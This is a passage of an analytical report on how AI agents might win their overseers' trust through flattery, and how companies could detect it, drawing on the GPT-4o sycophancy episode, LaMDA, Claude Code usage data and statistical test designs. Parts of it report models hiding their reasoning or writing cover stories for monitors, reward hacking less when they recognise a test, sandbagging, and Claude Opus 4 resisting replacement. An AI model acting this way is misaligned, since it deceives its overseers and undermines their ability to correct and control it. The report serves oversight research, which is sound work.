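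Another approach is to plant known faults, as airports do when they project images of weapons into X-rays of baggage. Suppose an agent makes 200 changes a week, and reading one takes 10 minutes. Reading them all would take 33 hours, so an engineer reads a random 20, which takes a little over 3. If 2% of changes are faulty, she will see a real fault about once every two and a half weeks, and her attention is likely to wander. Planting two faults a week in her sample would give her more to find, and after five weeks the company would know how many of the ten she had caught. A reader who catches 90% of faults would miss four or more out of ten only about 1% of the time, so missing that many would be a clear sign that she needed a rest or a different task.

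Planted faults have to resemble the ones that matter, because a reviewer who gets good at spotting broken code may still not notice that a safety report leaves out an awkward result. Someone must also remove every planted fault before it does damage. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may try to score well on whatever is measured instead of reviewing carefully. If the company counted minutes per review, for instance, a busy engineer could leave the review window open while she did something else.

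A company can also ask people to make fewer decisions. It could let the agent do harmless things freely, group related changes into one review, and reserve human attention for permissions and anything hard to reverse. This fits the finding that people supervise badly when other work competes for their attention, provided they get time set aside for reviewing. However, it is difficult to decide in advance what is harmless, and a strategic agent would have an incentive to make a harmful change look routine.

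Regular work without the agent could preserve engineers' skills. In a separate experiment in the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues automated one of the three flight tasks for ten minutes at a time and found no lasting loss of performance when people returned to manual control. But results from ten-minute spells provide little evidence about engineers who have not debugged a training run by hand for a year. Regular manual work would also take up engineers' time, which the company bought the agent to save.

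Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and separating them from people who benefit when the agent's work is approved. The second measure resembles the Gujarat reform, which stopped polluting plants from choosing and paying their own auditors. A new reviewer has no history with the agent and no deadline that depends on it, but also knows less about the project and may miss a fault that the regular team would see at once.

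Any of these measures could also make people reject good work. To find out whether a measure has improved calibration, a company would have to count both the good changes that reviewers rejected and the faulty ones they accepted. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted fault, but the team would soon start bypassing her review.

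## Records and cases from deployed systems

A company that sells an AI agent can see how people supervise it over months, whereas laboratory sessions last a few hours. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on records of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

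Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift, as users gain experience, from checking every step in advance to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

The interruptions are weaker evidence of vigilance than they seem. Users most often interrupted to supply a correction or missing technical context (32%), but 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to carry on alone. The rate per turn can also rise while the rate per action falls. Suppose a beginner's turns contain 5 actions and an experienced user's contain 20. A beginner who interrupts 5% of turns does so once every 100 actions, while an experienced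 user who interrupts 9% does so about once every 222. The experienced user, who no longer approves actions one by one, would then interrupt less than half as often for the same amount of work.

### Why people let agents do more

Better models would justify some of the extra freedom. Among Anthropic staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. However, Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded. Better models also cannot easily explain the whole trend. The longest 0.1% of turns grew smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, without the jumps one would expect whenever a more capable model came out.

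Users may also have learned what the agent does well. If so, they would probably give it the most freedom on tasks where it rarely fails or where mistakes do little harm. But among business customers who build agents on Claude, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical in a long task, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users. Both explanations are plausible, but neither means that complex work is safer to leave unchecked.

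The third possibility is misplaced trust, in which users approve more and miss more faults even though the agent's faults are no rarer. Anthropic's usage records contain no independent count of faults, so they cannot separate this from the other two explanations. The comparison between beginners and veterans is also partly between different people. It covers only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February averaged about five a day. People whom the agent had let down badly had probably stopped using it by then. Some veterans may have changed a default setting only because it annoyed them.

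Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. That figure alone is weak evidence of careless approval, because most requests are harmless, though the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude shows them. To test whether users catch dangerous requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and partway through replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who met the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already seen 50 or more requests.

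Anthropic published the results to support its decision to replace human approval with an automated check. The testers had no code to lose, so engineers protecting their own work would probably do better. But the testers also hadn't spent months working with Claude on friendly terms, so the decline probably reflects approval fatigue more than affection for Claude.

### What Anthropic's staff hand over

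The people whose trust matters most for this threat model work at AI companies. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and compared 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August. Staff estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier. Per transcript, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, and the number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

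Much of this looks like good calibration. More than half the staff said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. They preferred to hand over tasks that were dull, unimportant or easy to check, and most kept design decisions for themselves. Several described trusting Claude with harder work as it succeeded on easier work. One compared this to using Google Maps at first only for unfamiliar routes and now on the daily commute, trusting it to account for all the options.

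Other staff gave Claude work because they did not understand it well, which made the results difficult to check. One admitted to knowing little about Git or Linux, two basic software tools, and said that Claude made up for this. A security engineer said Claude once proposed something that was "really smart in the dangerous way", and that only someone with experience would have recognised as a problem. Some staff feared that they were losing the skills they needed to supervise Claude. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision", and some engineers now do certain tasks by hand to maintain their skills.

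The transcripts also show who relies on the model. By August 2025, the team that trains new versions of Claude was using Claude Code mostly to build new features, which often meant running additional experiments, so Claude was already helping to build its successors. The security team used it mostly to understand code and its security implications. A model in this position could cause serious harm, which is the fourth link. But nothing suggests that Claude got there through ingratiation, since a company that makes a coding agent has obvious reasons to use it.

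Many staff also took their questions to Claude first. One employee estimated that 80% to 90% of their questions went to Claude, and some said they consulted colleagues less. That could weaken the fifth link's main safeguard, since colleagues who talk less have fewer chances to compare what an agent told each of them.

The survey's answers were not anonymous, the respondents worked for Anthropic, which sells Claude, and keen users were probably more likely to reply. Anyone who trusted Claude too much could not report it because they would not know it. Anthropic did not say whether the staff who most enjoyed working with Claude checked its work least, which is the comparison relevant to ingratiation.

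### Conversations that users rated well

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found that people's ratings often encourage conversations that weaken their judgment. They used Claude to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgments or decisions that ought to express their own values.

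Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software. False beliefs mostly came from sycophancy. Users looked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and they built on its answer.

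Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which the user had visibly adopted a false belief. The share was well below average only when users had acted against their own values on the basis of Claude's words or judgments. These users often said they regretted it, for instance after sending a message that Claude had written.

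People therefore seem to punish the harm they notice. An engineer would presumably give a thumbs down to an agent whose code crashed, but she would have no reason to do so if the agent had wrongly assured her that a safety test was sound and no one found the flaw.

Companies do not have to train on raw ratings, however. Sharma and colleagues also examined a preference model, a program that scores answers during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite answers that would weaken a user's judgment, and had the program choose the best of up to 32 replies. Its choices contained about as many of these answers as a random selection would, so it had neither picked up the users' preference nor corrected for it.

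These results are weaker evidence about engineers than the large sample suggests. The rate for software is low partly because the first filter removed purely technical conversations and the rating scale treated help with technical tasks as harmless. An engineer who let Claude decide how to test a new model might not have been counted. The user ratings also applied to whole conversations, and users might have liked a different answer just as much. Risky conversations became more common among those that users rated during 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the change was in the models, the users, or only the kind of user who leaves a rating.

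People may keep relying on a system they don't trust. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt it had made her more capable overall. A medical student was also unmoved after receiving an invented figure in reply to an investment question, saying, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

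Beacock and colleagues interviewed only people who had already built AI into their lives, so their sample left out anyone who had given up on it after a bad error. Still, the interviews complicate the second link. A team might know that its agent makes things up and keep widening its access anyway, because the team can no longer imagine working without it.

### How an overly flattering GPT-4o reached the public

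OpenAI's GPT-4o is the best-documented case of people's approval shaping a model and then a decision about it. OpenAI launched the model in ChatGPT in May 2024 and had updated it several times before releasing another update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

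OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of those that informed the launch measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of other users. The users who tried the new version liked it, but some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' approval over the testers' impressions, and later described this as the wrong call.

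Accounts differ on how clearly staff warned about sycophancy. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag it, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. According to The Decoder's report on a *New York Times* investigation, the team responsible for the model's tone found the version too sycophantic and advised against releasing it, but management overruled them for the sake of engagement. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* cites four employees who said users preferred this version and were more likely to return to it daily.

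On either account, at least some of the specialists who talked to the model before its release sensed a problem, as Jones's bystanders did. The model's appeal to customers outweighed their doubts because the company had measured that appeal, while the doubts remained impressions. A company whose safety staff are hard to charm could still make the same mistake if its managers base their decisions on a measure of popularity.

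By Sunday 27 April, soon after the release, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first explanation, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Because so many people used the update, its faults were unlikely to go unnoticed. Far fewer people would see the faults of an agent that works only inside a company.

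### The protest that brought GPT-4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users objected. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, whose writer said GPT-4o was more than a tool and had helped with anxiety and depression. Ticong (2025) reports in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* that the company restored the model for paying users within days. Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, attributes the reversal to a backlash over GPT-5's colder manner. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, remarked on how attached some people had become to particular models.

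The reprieve lasted six months. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, since only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by late 2025, so 0.1% could still be several hundred thousand people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold. This time the company went ahead with the removal, although software developers could still use the model through OpenAI's programming interface (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

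Users' campaign for GPT-4o is the clearest case in which people's attachment to a model helped to change an oversight decision. There is no evidence that GPT-4o sought this. Training had favoured answers that users liked, and users campaigned for the model because they liked the result, so the training signal and then the market selected for pleasing behaviour.

Attachment was only one of the reasons OpenAI restored GPT-4o. OpenAI says that some paying users wanted the model back because they preferred its warmth and needed more time to move creative work to another model. The company had also removed it abruptly, and subscribers were cancelling. OpenAI might have restored a cold but useful model too. Separating these causes would require comparing GPT-4o with equally useful models that users loved less, and no company has run that experiment.

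The influence came through customers and revenue, so it did not depend on anyone at OpenAI being fond of the model. GPT-4o itself gained very little. It received no new access and no reduction in monitoring, and OpenAI considered it fit to sell throughout. The more lasting effect may have been on its successors. OpenAI says that the feedback directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users can now adjust a model's warmth and enthusiasm. A pleasing trait can therefore persist in later models without any model planning for it.

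A single case like this shows that something can happen, but not how often it does. The known cases are also not a fair sample. The public heard about the GPT-4o case because users protested openly. If a team of engineers persuaded a manager not to replace an agent they liked, the decision might be recorded only in the minutes of a meeting, so the lack of reported cases inside companies is only weak evidence that there are none.

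### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

One case does concern an employee, Blake Lemoine, who was an engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation. In autumn 2021 he began talking to LaMDA, the company's experimental chatbot, to check whether it produced discriminatory or hateful language, which made him one of its overseers. According to *The Washington Post*, which broke the story in June 2022, these conversations persuaded Lemoine that LaMDA was sentient.

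Lemoine took the claim to Google's executives in April 2022. The company's reviewers, who included ethicists and technologists, told him that the evidence did not support it. He then invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoke to a representative of a congressional committee. Google put him on paid leave in June for breaching its confidentiality policy, and he published a transcript of his conversations with the system. He also wrote that LaMDA wanted researchers to ask for its consent before experimenting on it. Google dismissed him in July, saying that he had persistently violated its employment and data security policies. It called his claims wholly unfounded.

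If Google had agreed to seek LaMDA's consent, what the system said would have limited what its developers could do with it. The first three links were partly present in one person. The system said things that moved him, he believed more than most experts thought the evidence supported, and he pressed the company to change how it treated the system. The third link broke because he could not make the decision himself and the people who could were unconvinced.

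LaMDA's conduct fits a tendency to please that was selected in training better than it fits a campaign for rights. In the transcript, Lemoine told the system he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked whether this was true. It agreed emphatically. When the *Post*'s reporter, Nitasha Tiku, asked whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine said this was because Tiku had never treated LaMDA like a person, so it had supposed that she wanted a robot. But if a system gives each person the answer they seem to expect, its answers are little evidence of whether it has an inner life.

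The LaMDA case shows that a system far weaker than today's could turn a trained evaluator into its advocate. One case can't establish how many evaluators would respond the same way, and most people who worked with LaMDA did not publicly advocate for it. Google also found it easy to refuse Lemoine's requests, because LaMDA was a research project with few deadlines depending on it, and Lemoine had broken company rules and acted largely alone. A company would find it harder to dismiss twenty respected engineers who relied on an agent every day and asked through the proper channels for slightly less monitoring.

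Lemoine at least put his name to his claims and published the conversations behind them, so others could judge them. Rumours that a company's staff revere one of its models come with no named source or published record, so they are not evidence for or against ingratiation.

### Interviews before retirement

In November 2025 Anthropic set out a different way to treat models that people have become attached to. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, it promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model about its development and use before retiring it, and to record any preferences the model has about future models.

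Anthropic gave several reasons. Users who value a particular model lose something when it is retired, and researchers can still learn from old models. Models might also have morally relevant preferences or experiences. The remaining reason was safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 had argued against its replacement by another model, and when it had no acceptable way to prevent this, its aversion to being shut down sometimes led it to misbehave. If a model loses less when it is retired, it may have less reason to resist.

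Anthropic did not promise to grant models' requests. But it had tried the interview procedure on Claude Sonnet 3.6, whose answers were broadly neutral about its retirement and included two requests. Anthropic then granted both by standardising the interviews and giving more support to users who had grown attached to particular models.

These were sensible requests, and granting them gave the model no power, but this is a documented case of a company changing its procedures partly because of what a model said it wanted. An open channel like this has advantages over informal influence, because staff can read the request, ask who would benefit from it, and refuse. The risk would be greater if a model's stated wishes began to affect its permissions or monitoring, because a model that had learned to sound modest and considerate would be the hardest to refuse. The interview cannot show whether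 the preferences are genuine, since training shapes everything a model says, including what it says about retirement.

### Staff who distrust their strongest models

The most recent reports from inside AI companies describe employees' fear of the models much more than affection for them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. In internal tests, the companies had found these models difficult or impossible to contain. Some insiders thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted to stop training new models.

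This is evidence against the idea that powerful models are lulling everyone who works on them. Its strength is hard to judge because the sources were anonymous and nobody has counted how many employees share their view. People who are alarmed may also be more willing to talk to a reporter than people who are content.

Some of the behavior the sources described resembles ingratiation aimed at automated overseers. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. According to Mills, researchers said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a deceptive "cover story" to satisfy the monitors.

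People can fear a model's powers and still use it carelessly. An engineer may sign a petition against releasing a model and approve its commands unread the same day, because the two involve different habits and only signing the petition feels like a decision about safety. Staff also worried that executives would put profit first or had lost touch with the dangers. If so, what matters may be the trust of the people who make the final decision, who were not the ones who spoke to Mills.

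The researchers have some power of their own. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that a small group of sought-after scientists has changed company policy, partly because rivals would gladly hire them. Employees say they helped move OpenAI from opposing regulation towards working with lawmakers, though the company attributes its positions to what it sees in its own technology. When a researcher resigned from Anthropic and publicly criticised its safety practices, several colleagues still at the company endorsed the criticism.

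Because these researchers have that influence, a model that won the confidence of a few of them would gain more than one that was popular with a thousand ordinary users. But people who argue openly with their employers are also the most likely to object when a team becomes too comfortable with its agent. The disputes that Curi describes show how much these researchers' opinions count, but none was about affection for a model, so they don't show how a model might affect those opinions.

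Mills reports that people at both companies have discussed one remedy, keeping future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Internal-only use would protect the public from misuse, but it would also make the staff's judgment matter even more. The millions of outsiders who exposed GPT-4o's flattery within a weekend would have no access to such a model, leaving only the staff who depend on it most to judge it.

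## How AI companies could detect it

An engineer who trusts an agent too much cannot tell by introspection, because misplaced trust feels the same as deserved trust. Her company can instead test whether the model changes its answers to suit what someone would like to hear, and whether its overseers give it approval and access that the quality of its work does not explain. The company needs both kinds of test, because the model's flattery may not affect anyone, and reviewers may be careless for reasons unrelated to the model's manner.

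### Questions with an unwelcome answer

The simplest test gives the model work on which the pleasing answer and the true answer differ. Researchers collect research plans whose quality they already know, some sound and some with a serious flaw, and ask the model whether to go ahead with each. They vary only what the request reveals about the manager's hopes. The results might look like this invented example:

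| Request | Approves sound plans | Approves flawed plans |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90% | 20% |
| Manager hopes to go ahead | 95% | 45% |
| Manager hopes to drop the plan | 70% | 10% |

The full table shows that the model's judgments shift towards the manager's opinion, whether the manager is enthusiastic or sceptical. A company that tested only sound plans would conclude that an enthusiastic manager makes the model slightly more accurate, and one that tested only flawed plans would conclude the same about a sceptical manager. Including sound plans also exposes a model that has learned to object to everything, since it would reject most of them as well as catching every flaw in the others.

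A company can also look for signs of ingratiation in the mistakes it finds during ordinary work. On questions where an error could as easily go either way, about half of an unbiased model's errors should favour the result the team hoped for. A split at least as uneven as 35 out of 50 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But teams check disappointing results more closely, so they find more of the errors that made results look worse. The errors they miss therefore probably favour the team's hopes more often than the ones they record.

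### Changing the reader

Researchers can also keep the task fixed and change the reader. The model might write up the same failed experiment for an intern, a colleague and the head of research. A good report for an executive is shorter than one for a colleague, so the researchers should score only whether each report includes a few facts they chose beforehand, such as that the team could not reproduce the main result.

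If the model omits that fact only from the version for the head of research, she has good reason to distrust its reports. The omission would not be evidence of a strategy, because models learn from human writing, and people write deferentially to their superiors. A better test compares what the model writes for two managers of equal rank, only one of whom decides what it may access. A model that was only deferring to rank would treat them alike, while one that wanted more access would have a reason to please the manager who could grant it. Even if the model did favor that manager, it might have learned to please graders and mistaken the manager for one.

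Readers should also differ in how easily praise wins them over. The model Williams and colleagues trained flattered only the users who would reward it, so an average over all readers could miss this behavior. A model that always hid a flaw from one reader in 50, and from nobody else, would raise the overall omission rate by only two percentage points.

### Beliefs and internal activity

Højmark and colleagues teach copies of a model opposite things about what its grader wants. AI companies could extend this method to the people who set the model's permissions. They would teach one copy that the security team likes reassuring reports, and another that it likes alarming ones. If the copies then described the same incident differently, the model would be adapting its reports to the people who control its access.

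Researchers can also train a small program, called a probe, to predict from the model's activations (the numbers each of its layers passes on) whether, for example, the model expects its reader to be pleased. Finding this expectation would prove little, because any competent writer considers the reader's reaction, and a model could foresee a manager's disappointment and still report the bad news. The researchers should therefore weaken the representation of expected approval, much as Anthropic did with the representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5. If the model then reported flaws it had left out before, expected approval had been affecting its judgment, whereas merely blunter wording would point to an effect on its tone.

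A probe used on everyday work would also raise many false alarms. Suppose 1% of an agent's 10,000 reviews are slanted, and a probe flags 80% of the slanted ones and 5% of the rest. It would flag 80 slanted reviews and 495 honest ones, so only about one flag in seven would be right. That is still far better than reading reviews at random, provided that the people checking the flags don't give up because of the false alarms.

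### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness weakens each of these methods. Anthropic observed this in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had trained to reward hack habitually. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the result of a coding test in which the model cheated significantly less when researchers presented the test as an evaluation of reward hacking. The model often reasoned that not cheating was the desired behaviour there. The same framing made no significant difference to the model before the reward-hacking training.

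A model that recognises a planted flaw will also infer that the examiner wants it reported. When researchers change the reader's rank, the model may assume the same examiner is reading both versions and give both the same answer. A capable model might also notice that someone had implanted its beliefs about the security team. Probes are less exposed to this problem, since a model probably has less control over its activations than over its answers. But activations recorded during an obvious test only show how the model works in such tests, so researchers also need to record them during real work.

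If a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, then

measured effect = true effect × (1 − share of tests recognised)

In the invented table, an enthusiastic manager raised approval of flawed plans by 25 points. If that were the true effect, but the model recognised 60% of the tests and showed no effect in those, researchers would measure only 10 points. They would also need about six times as many trials to detect it, because the number required grows with the inverse square of the effect, as it does for exaggerated confidence. Finding no effect would therefore be weak evidence that the model doesn't ingratiate, though a positive result would still be informative.

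One remedy is to use real cases from the company's archive, such as an old experiment whose results everyone believed until someone found a bug. But removing every hint of judgment from the test might go too far. According to thezvi, the reward-hacking version of Opus still looked fairly well aligned when nothing in its situation suggested a reward or a grader. A test for ingratiation needs someone whose approval is worth having, and that person should look like a colleague rather than an examiner.

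A company can also check its tests on a deliberately flawed model, which researchers call a model organism. It could train an agent to please reviewers, hide it among ordinary agents, and see whether its testers could pick it out. Tests that catch such an agent may still miss a more skilled flatterer. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview, draws on experiments with model organisms, but Anthropic had less confidence in them because they used Claude Sonnet 4 models, which were much less capable than Mythos Preview.

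### Testing the overseers

To test whether an agent's manner affects its reviewers, a company can show them the same work in two versions. A program rewrites half of the agent's reports in plain prose, removing the compliments, the apologies and the agent's name but keeping every claim and number. The company then randomly assigns which reviewer gets which version. If the originals receive higher marks, the reviewers are responding to something besides the content. Someone has to check the rewrites, because cutting a phrase like "I'm not sure this will hold" to change the tone could also remove a warning. Reviewers who work with the agent every day may still recognise its work.

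Removing a report's ingratiating tone doesn't change whether it supports the manager's favourite hypothesis. To measure the effect of this agreement, a company needs work whose faults it already knows.

A company can test whether reviewers are too lenient with a familiar agent by planting faults in the work they review and randomly attributing each faulty change to either that agent or a newly installed system. Suppose reviewers catch 50% of the faults under the familiar name and 75% under the new one. Part of that gap may be reasonable, since a busy reviewer should spend more time on the less proven system. If they catch 50% under both names, the missed faults are more likely due to fatigue or lack of skill, and making the agent less charming would not help. The company should tell staff that it runs such trials, but not which items are part of them.

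Over a longer period, the company can compare an agent's freedom with its measured reliability. In this invented record, people from outside the team fully examine a random sample of the agent's changes, because the team's own reviewers would find fewer faults as they became careless.

| Quarter | Changes accepted unread | Faults per 1,000 changes audited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 12 |
| 2 | 30% | 8 |
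| 3 | 50% | 8 |
| 4 | 70% | 8 |

Better work might explain the rise in the second quarter, but not the later ones. The team may have had good reasons for those, such as having been too cautious at first. The company can judge this only if someone recorded the reason for each rise. If the early reasons were test results and the later ones were that the agent had never let anyone down, the basis of the team's trust has changed.

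### How many decisions a test needs

Suppose a company wants to know whether an agent's pleasing manner raises the share of its requests that staff approve from 50% to 60%. It removes that manner from a random half of the requests. By the usual convention, the test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size, known as its power, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. The number of decisions needed in each half, or arm, is

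n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 384

The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket measures how much the decisions vary by chance, and the last is the effect the company hopes to detect. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so the test needs about 390 decisions per arm, or 780 in all.

Engineers may approve 780 code changes in a week, but few companies make that many decisions about releasing a model or giving an agent access to the training machines. At 40 such decisions a year, the test would take almost 20 years, and the company would have replaced the agent many times by then. With only one year's decisions, 20 in each arm, the company could reliably detect only a jump as large as 50% to about 90%. The test could easily miss an influence large enough to matter, so a finding of "no significant difference"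 would offer little reassurance.

The number needed is often higher, because decisions by the same person resemble each other. If each reviewer saw only one version and made 30 decisions with a correlation of only 0.05 between them, the company would need about 950 decisions per version. Letting every reviewer see some requests in each version avoids most of this increase. Audits of rare faults need even more data. To distinguish 12 faults per 1,000 changes from 8 with the same statistical power, auditors would have to examine about 9,700 changes in each quarter, which would take about 1,600 hours at 10 minutes per change.

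Ratings on a scale carry more information than yes-or-no decisions. About 165 ratings per arm would be enough to detect a shift of 0.31 standard deviations, the average effect of flattery in Gordon's analysis. But a manager may rate an agent more highly and still refuse it access, so the company would be measuring the second link instead of the third. It could also stage as many imaginary access requests as it liked, though people decide differently when nothing is at stake. Several companies could run the same trial and pool their results.

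### Rotation, blind review and fixed rules

When there are too few decisions for statistical analysis, a company can still make individual misjudgments easier to spot. One way is to rotate reviewers and have the old and new reviewers separately judge the same week's work at each handover. If the new reviewer rejects twice as many changes, she may have noticed problems her predecessor had stopped seeing, or she may not understand the project. A third person would have to examine the disputed changes to find out which. Choosing the handover date at random would prevent a team from postponing it whenever the agent was doing something the team didn't want questioned.

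For a major decision, a small panel could review the evidence and record its verdict before learning the agent's name or the team's recommendation. A company that makes only ten such decisions a year can examine every disagreement between the panel and the team. However, the panel can judge only the evidence it is given. If the agent prepared that evidence, the panel also needs some that the agent did not produce or select.

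If a company decides in advance when to give an agent more freedom, it will have a record of each exception instead of a vague drift. Suppose it writes down in January that an agent may work on training code unsupervised after 3,000 audited changes with no more than ten faults. If a manager asks in May to waive the last thousand changes, someone has to ask why. The company can also track how often it makes exceptions for each agent and who requested them.

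Such rules work only if the company keeps them. thezvi expects that when a leading AI company's model crosses a risk threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find a reason to disregard it, and argues that commitments are for exactly these cases. Anthropic revised two of its thresholds between its risk reports of February and August 2026. There is no sign that anyone's fondness for a model influenced those revisions. But an ingratiating model would be very good at seeming harmless, so a rule offers little protection against it if the company sets the rule aside whenever the risk seems low.

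### Inability, control and trustworthiness

A company has to decide from all this evidence whether to use a model. Dassanayake and colleagues propose a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a particular use of a system will not carry an unacceptable risk. They set out three arguments a company could make about the manipulation of its staff.

An inability argument claims that the model could not manipulate staff even if it tried. The best evidence would come from trials with human participants, using a version of the model that is willing to manipulate them. Dassanayake and colleagues give the example of requiring 99% confidence that the model succeeds in fewer than 0.1% of attempts at each task. Meeting this standard would take about 4,600 attempts per task even if they all failed, because a model with a 0.1% success rate has a 1% chance of failing that many times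 in a row. A model might also fail deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. A sudden improvement when it believes nobody is watching would be strong evidence of this.

A company could argue instead that the model lacks an ability it would need, such as awareness of its situation, long-term planning or an understanding of people's minds. Dassanayake and colleagues consider this argument weaker because their list of necessary abilities may be incomplete. It has also become harder to make since 2025, when they could point out that leading models struggled with long-term planning. By April 2026, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a specialist hours or days.

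In a control argument, a company accepts that a model might be able and willing to manipulate staff, but argues that its safeguards would stop the model from causing unacceptable harm.

In a trustworthiness argument, a company claims that the model would not try. Dassanayake and colleagues think the current methods of showing this are largely insufficient. A company can give a model tempting opportunities to misbehave, known as honeypots, but good behaviour in them is weaker evidence if the model knows it is being tested. Training records showing that deceptive behaviour was consistently rejected add some confidence, but they don't prove how the model will behave in use.

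These arguments concern a system that pursues a goal its developers would reject. But a model can flatter without any plan because training favoured flattery, and then there is no deliberate attempt to gain influence for a honeypot to expose. To cover this kind of flattery, a safety case would also have to show, by testing the staff, that they rely on the model as much as its reliability at each task warrants.

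### What companies measure now

Since the GPT-4o episode, companies have measured sycophancy more openly. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the testing report released with the model in August 2025, gave the main version a sycophancy score of 0.052, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better). In early measurements of real use, OpenAI found that sycophancy had fallen by 69% in answers to free users and 75% in answers to paying users. These figures measure how often the model gave customers sycophantic answers, not how the answers affected anyone or whether the model flattered OpenAI's own engineers.

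Most academic tests of sycophancy don't measure how people perceive it. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues made this criticism in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025), which identified five ways researchers had measured the behaviour. A benchmark might count a model as sycophantic for changing its answer after an objection, even when the person who objected thought it had listened to a good point. It might also miss agreement in a neutral tone, which Sun and Wang's participants found comparatively authentic. To oversee a model, a company needs to know which answers its engineers take as signs of competence, and whether those answers come from competent work.

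In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy that sets out when its models need stronger safeguards. The threshold covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. Testing for that ability would also help to show how far a model could manipulate a company's own staff. But a model could fall well below the threshold and still be agreeable enough that a small team stops checking its work.

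Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI and how AI influences people, took part in Hackenburg and colleagues' study of political persuasion. The study's design would suit an experiment on overseers that replaced the political question with a decision about an agent's access.

### Influence over staff in Anthropic's risk reports

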